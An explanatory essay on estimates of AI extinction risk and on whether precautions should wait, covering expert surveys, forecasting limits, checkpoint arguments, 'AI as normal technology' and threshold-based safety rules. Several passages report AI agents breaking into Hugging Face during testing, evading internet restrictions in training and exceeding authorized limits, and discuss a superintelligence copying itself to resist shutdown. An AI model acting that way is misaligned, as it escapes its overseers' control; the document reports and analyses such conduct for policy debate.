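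Estimates also vary with how the question is asked. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that in both 2016 and 2022 the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". A separate survey by Zhang and colleagues, with similar wording, found 2 percent.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI might cause it. Another study, which Portfolio mentions, gives this objection some support. When more than 4,000 AI researchers could name any concern, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main one. But a person can think a disaster has a 5 percent chance and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist. The open question measured researchers' main concerns, so researchers in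 both studies could still give similar estimates of the probability of extinction.

The response rate is a bigger weakness. If only 20 percent of the people who didn't reply would have given a risk of 10 percent or more, the share among everyone AI Impacts invited would be about 23 percent instead of 51. In the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. This is mildly reassuring, but worried people in every group may still have been keener to answer. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less and so received fewer invitations.

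### Estimates from 2026

The newest estimates are harder to compare. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an MIT study, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given 0.35 percent for the same date.

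Most of that jump probably comes from how the two studies defined a catastrophe. In the MIT study, more than a million deaths counted, but so did losses of over $100 billion or civilization-scale damage to privacy or democracy. A severe cyberattack could therefore qualify without killing anyone. In the tournament, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people. Nearly all of the 272 experts had also worked on AI risk for at least two years, so they were probably more worried than most.

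IDM presents these results alongside the tournament's 3 percent estimate of the chance of extinction. It doesn't mention that 3 percent was the experts' median, or that the superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that.

A smaller poll, by the publication Cybernews, reached 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30 percent found it very plausible that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. Respondents did not have to give a number, so someone who put the chance at 2 percent and someone who put it at 60 percent could both choose "somewhat plausible".

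Self-selection can distort such figures greatly. Before a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI, the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their median fell in the 40 to 60 percent range, roughly ten times the researchers' figure of 5 percent. Slightly different wording and advances in AI since the survey may explain part of the gap, but people who choose to attend such an event are unlikely to be typical.

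The same caution applies to the insiders who spoke out that autumn. In Palisade Research's interviews with current and former staff of AI companies, Geoffrey Irving compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10 percent or more, which he called absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* points out that Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative. The interviews can show that some well-informed people are very worried, but not how many.

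Evan Hubinger distinguishes between present AI systems and later ones. He put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent, but soon added that the risk from the models then available was low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. His estimate therefore depends almost entirely on what developers build next and whether anyone learns to control it, so saying that today's chatbots are harmless does not contradict it.

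Geoffrey Hinton defended that 10 percent, but told the BBC in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Together, his remarks mean that he can't rule the figure out but hasn't calculated it.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

People normally trust forecasters because of their track record, but no one has a track record on human extinction. Most of the evidence that some people forecast well comes from political questions that were settled within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one study in which experts beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some subjects, though they were much less accurate than they were over short periods. Nobody has tested forecasts that reach to 2100.

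In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament questions that had since been settled, and found no clear relationship between how accurate people had been and how worried they were about the long run. The superforecasters' good record in other fields is therefore a weak reason to prefer their low estimates, especially as they had underestimated AI's progress by more than the experts had. But predicting an AI's score on a mathematics test is a different skill from predicting how a society would respond to a dangerous AI.

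Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would do little to show which forecast is better. Suppose someone in 2023 found the sceptics' 0.12 percent and the concerned group's 20 percent equally believable. If no catastrophe happens by 2100, the odds will favour the sceptics' figure by only about five to four (0.9988 to 0.80). Evidence about earlier steps towards a catastrophe, such as whether AI systems resist being shut down, could distinguish the two views much sooner.

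Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. In a side experiment on American college graduates, Karger and colleagues varied how they asked about extinction. People who had to give a percentage typically gave a few percent. Others saw examples of rare events and could answer in the form "1 in so many", and their median was far below one in a million. Few members of the public have a settled opinion for either method to measure.

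Practised forecasters do better than that, but not perfectly. Between the beginning and end of the 2023 project, the lowest forecast in the sceptical group rose a thousandfold, from 0.0000001 to 0.0001 percent, without visibly changing the group's average. The median is steadier, but 0.12 percent is not meaningfully different from 0.05 or 0.3 percent.

The move from 5 to 10 percent in the AI Impacts surveys is likewise too small to support a strong conclusion. The gap between 0.12 and 20 percent, however, shows that the two groups really expected different things, because both answered the same carefully defined question and had two months to think about it. Even so, many of the sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

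## Should precautions wait until the danger is nearer?

Two people who agree on the probability of a catastrophe can still disagree about when to act. One may want governments to wait until they know more, while the other fears that by then it will be too late. Precautions range from safety research and incident reports to licences for AI developers or a complete halt to development, and an argument that justifies one of these may not justify another.

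### The case for waiting

Adam Thierer, who developed much of the theory of technopanics, also defends "permissionless innovation". The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at George Mason University, defines this as letting innovation continue and dealing with any problems later, unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. The centre contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which it defines as holding back an innovation until its developers show that it will do no harm. Hardly any invention could pass that test, and many people who favour precautions would ask for much less.

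In the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer argues that when fear of the worst case guides policy, people learn less about new technology and get fewer services, higher prices and a lower standard of living. O'Sullivan, in *Don't Let Regulators Ruin AI*, applies this argument to AI, which she expects to save lives in medicine and transport and add trillions of dollars to the economy. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) cites J. Storrs Hall's claim that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. Nuclear power is probably his best example, because smoke killed people near coal plants that ran in place of unbuilt reactors.

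Early rules may also be bad rules. A law written in 2016 might have focused on programs that learn games by trial and error and missed language models. The National Law Review warns that early rules could lock in present technology, and points out that existing laws on contracts, privacy and faulty products already apply to AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more broadly that the urge to legislate is usually stronger than the case for it.

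Grady and Castro want legislators to put off new rules for generative AI until the last stage of the panic cycle, and then to aim them at actual harms. That is reasonable for fears about music or essay-writing. But the last stage arrives only when people have stopped being afraid, which may never happen if the technology is dangerous. Legislators also can't wait for extinction to happen before they act. Thierer's exception for a "compelling case" deals with this better, though it doesn't settle what evidence would be compelling.

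### The case for starting early

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell answered Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars by comparing AI research to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. He also wrote that the right time to worry depends both on when the problem will arrive and on how long a solution takes to prepare. If astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit the earth in fifty years, nobody would say it was too soon to start work.

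If safeguards take ten years to build, people can start as late as 2037 for a danger that arrives in 2047, but they should have started by 2020 for one that arrives in 2030. Someone who doesn't know which date is right has a reason to start now. However, the asteroid comparison makes preparing look easier than it is, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and know what they have to deflect. Work on AI safeguards that starts too early may prepare people for the wrong kind of machine. Russell's point is therefore a stronger argument for research than for detailed rules.

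The other main argument for acting early comes from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time people see the need, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions adjust to a technology, and those with an interest in keeping it then obstruct efforts to control it. This is almost exactly what happened with leaded petrol. Companies that have reorganized their work around AI agents would probably resist giving them up too.

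People often cite the Collingridge dilemma in favour of early rules, but half of it supports waiting, because early rules have to rest on poor knowledge. Collingridge himself recommended choices that are easy to reverse if they prove mistaken. *Radical Optionality* applies a similar idea to government. It argues that AI may bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what risks it will create or how best to reduce them. Although this uncertainty can seem a reason to wait, the paper warns that "delay carries its own risks", so governments should build the capacity to act across many scenarios. Hiring people who can test AI systems, for example, restricts nobody and lets a government respond faster if restrictions later prove necessary.

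### Will there be a later chance to stop?

Anyone who wants to wait must believe that people will still be able to act later. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this belief as an argument about checkpoints.

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. At these checkpoints, people decide whether to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and leave it switched on.
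3. At each checkpoint, people have a chance to intervene.
4. Therefore people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions along the way.

Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of a malevolent and tamperproof doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity, because it would need people to supply energy and chips until machines could run the entire economy. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI wiping them out and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning about existential risk, though mainly from misuse.

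Swoboda and his co-authors doubt that any checkpoint after the first would help much, because a superintelligence could make money on the financial markets, break into military networks and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. This is plausible for a machine that surpasses people at nearly everything, but Pinker doubts that any machine will. The later checkpoints might still work against a system that is brilliant at programming but clumsy at much else. OpenAI, for instance, was able to shut down its agents in July 2026.

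The first checkpoint is more promising, according to the paper. But for it to work, developers would have to recognize that a system was dangerous before they built it, and they would all have to hold back. New abilities have often surprised developers, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risk. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked for a six-month pause, and no leading developer joined it.

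Several checkpoints may also be less reassuring than they sound. If people have an 80 percent chance of stopping the danger at each of five independent checkpoints, it gets past all five only about once in 3,000 times. But if one cause, such as a race between companies, means that people who fail at the first checkpoint also fail at the rest, the danger gets through one time in five.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

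Some critics object to early precautions because they think talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination and the spread of false information. *Nature* took this position in a 2023 editorial, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*).

Swoboda and colleagues divide the complaint into four claims: that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate about systems that don't exist yet. They find little evidence for any of them. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. In California in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. That is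 only one state, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the complaint were right.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of the complaint in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated what AI could do and, in the later studies, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

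The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't lower ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm, which rose slightly in the first study. There was some sign of distraction in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third study found no such drop. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

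This is good evidence that a person can take on a new worry without dropping an old one. It is much weaker evidence about legislatures, newspapers and research funders, which have limited time and money. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, defend the complaint as it applies to institutions. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, found many bold claims with little support, and argued that such speculation gets in the way of regulating present harms. However, they studied the quality of the papers, and that can't show whether the papers took attention from anything else. One of their examples of this speculation's influence is the California bill that Newsom vetoed.

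Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public action. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they concluded that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, the warnings were probably too weak to draw much attention away from other issues. But they reported this ten months before Jacob Coxon's post reached 100 million views, so their conclusion may be out of date.

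### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most developed middle position. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but left people in control. They present this comparison as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat AI.

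They expect the change to take decades because better AI methods affect the economy only after companies build products with them and people adopt those products. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their factories around it. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, needed only a few hours of practice. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

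Narayanan and Kapoor think the same caution will protect people from AI systems that act against their users' intentions. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them from the shop. Its owner would then shut it down, long before anybody trusted it with an important decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, meaning a society's capacity to deal with harm, to nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI. Examples of nonproliferation are licences for developers and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They think such limits are almost impossible to enforce and would leave society dependent on a few companies. They would rather strengthen defences at the point of attack. For example, a request to an AI model for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether a marketer or a thief will send it, but a mail filter can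 check the email for signs of fraud.

Some measures, such as protection for whistleblowers and early warning systems, would help whatever AI turns out to be like, but others would not. "AI as Normal Technology" admits that open models would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Unlike Thierer, the paper supports a good deal of regulation. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, notes that the paper's argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

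The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the economy but rejects their view of the risks. He argues that AI's abilities surprise even its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary rules against selling dangerous systems. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They agree that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganize a company first. They rely instead on the balance between attack and defence. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human can match, and because the tools were freely available, they became a standard part of defence.

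Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can't gain much time. A few months could still be useful if defenders used them well. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has done little to build resilience, which is a serious problem for a policy that depends on it.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks those who expect gradual effects are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035, but objects that gradual effects don't imply that AI is like earlier technologies. The objection is logically correct, because a gradual change can still end in sudden disaster, as when water rises slowly behind a weak dam until the dam breaks.

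The break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. They had expected the risks to come mainly from deployment, but these agents were still in testing. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories can't protect anyone from a system that escapes before it is deployed. The agents' misbehaviour also didn't lead to an immediate shutdown. But better isolation and monitoring are ordinary remedies of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

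### What each mistake would cost

Governments can err by taking harmful precautions against a false alarm or by ignoring a real threat. Suppose, for illustration, that early restrictions on AI would cause 8 million deaths by delaying new medicines and safer cars. Suppose also that all 8 billion people will die if the danger is real and nobody acts, but that early restrictions would halve the chance of this. The table gives the expected number of deaths.

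| Choice | The danger is real | It is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict AI now | 4,008 million | 8 million |
| Never restrict it | 8,000 million | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Restricting AI now saves 4,000 million × *p* lives on average and loses 8 million, so it is the better choice if *p* is above 0.2 percent. By this calculation, both the median superforecaster (0.38 percent) and the median expert (3 percent) in the 2022 tournament should favour restrictions.

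But people who wait may still be able to respond later. Let *C* be the cost of early restrictions, *L* the loss if nobody acts, *e* the share of the danger that early restrictions would remove, and *r* the share that a later response would remove. Ignoring the cost of the later response, acting early is better if

*p* > *C* / ((*e* − *r*) × *L*).

| Share of the danger a later response would remove | Early restrictions are better if *p* is above |
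|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| 25% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 1% |
| 49% | 10% |
| 50% | No value is high enough |

If a later response would remove 40 percent of the danger, the median superforecaster should wait and the median expert should act. If it would remove 49 percent, even someone who puts the risk at 10 percent is on the borderline between waiting and acting. Two people who agree on the probability of a catastrophe can therefore make opposite choices because they disagree about *r*. People who rely on later checkpoints are in effect claiming that *r* is almost as large as *e*, but the Collingridge dilemma suggests that it is much smaller.

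The downside of the precaution matters just as much. Whistleblower protection has little downside, so even a tiny probability of catastrophe justifies it. A long halt that resulted in 400 million deaths would be justified only if the probability of catastrophe were above 10 percent, even with no later chance to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. They say there is no useful reference class or precise model for deriving *p*, so estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. That is true, but a rough estimate is enough when every plausible value is on the same side of the threshold. Their other objection is stronger. They doubt that anyone knows whether a given policy would raise or lower the risk, and they believe nonproliferation may raise it. If it does, *e* is negative and no value of *p* would justify the policy.

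They also suggest that research could settle whether some of these risks exist. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. The two authors think the danger of a catastrophically misaligned AI is uncertain in a similar way. This is a good reason to fund the research before imposing a halt, provided we can get the answer before the danger arrives.

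### Rules that wait for a warning sign

A company or government can promise to take a precaution once it observes a certain capability or kind of behaviour, rather than taking it now or simply waiting. That way, it avoids the burden of the precaution unless the danger comes closer. This works only if tests detect the danger in time, the safeguards are ready, and somebody keeps the promise.

OpenAI, for example, uses danger thresholds to trigger precautions. Axios reported that when GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the company said only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities in that field. The trigger worked as intended, but the model reached that level only seven months after OpenAI's first "High" rating. If work on a safeguard had started at that first rating and taken a year, the safeguard would not have been ready.

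OpenAI has also stopped work because of how its models behaved. In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, according to Axios. In September an agent got around internet restrictions during training, and the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place, according to the Associated Press. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests.

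Because developers couldn't agree on a pause in 2023, Swoboda and his co-authors had seen no good reason to expect them to act responsibly when the stakes were highest. OpenAI's decisions are some evidence against that pessimism. But the company acted alone and decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. Its competitors were free to continue, and METR found that autumn that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

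A company can also withdraw its promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September six technology companies signed an accord at the White House covering internal controls and outside auditors. But no court can enforce the accord, and the Associated Press described it as a way for the companies to police themselves.

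Laws are harder to abandon, but governments can postpone them. In July 2026 the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 129 days, AI systems will be able to handle tasks about fourteen times as long by December 2027 as they could in July 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027, Mondaq reports. These dates are set in advance, so the rules won't take effect sooner if capability grows faster than legislators expected.

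A law that responds to warning signs works only if regulators hear about them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that the European duty to report serious incidents has important limitations that could let cases like the Hugging Face break-in go unreported. Its other two examples of this risk are a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. If companies can keep such incidents to themselves, regulators may not learn that the danger has grown until it is too late to act.
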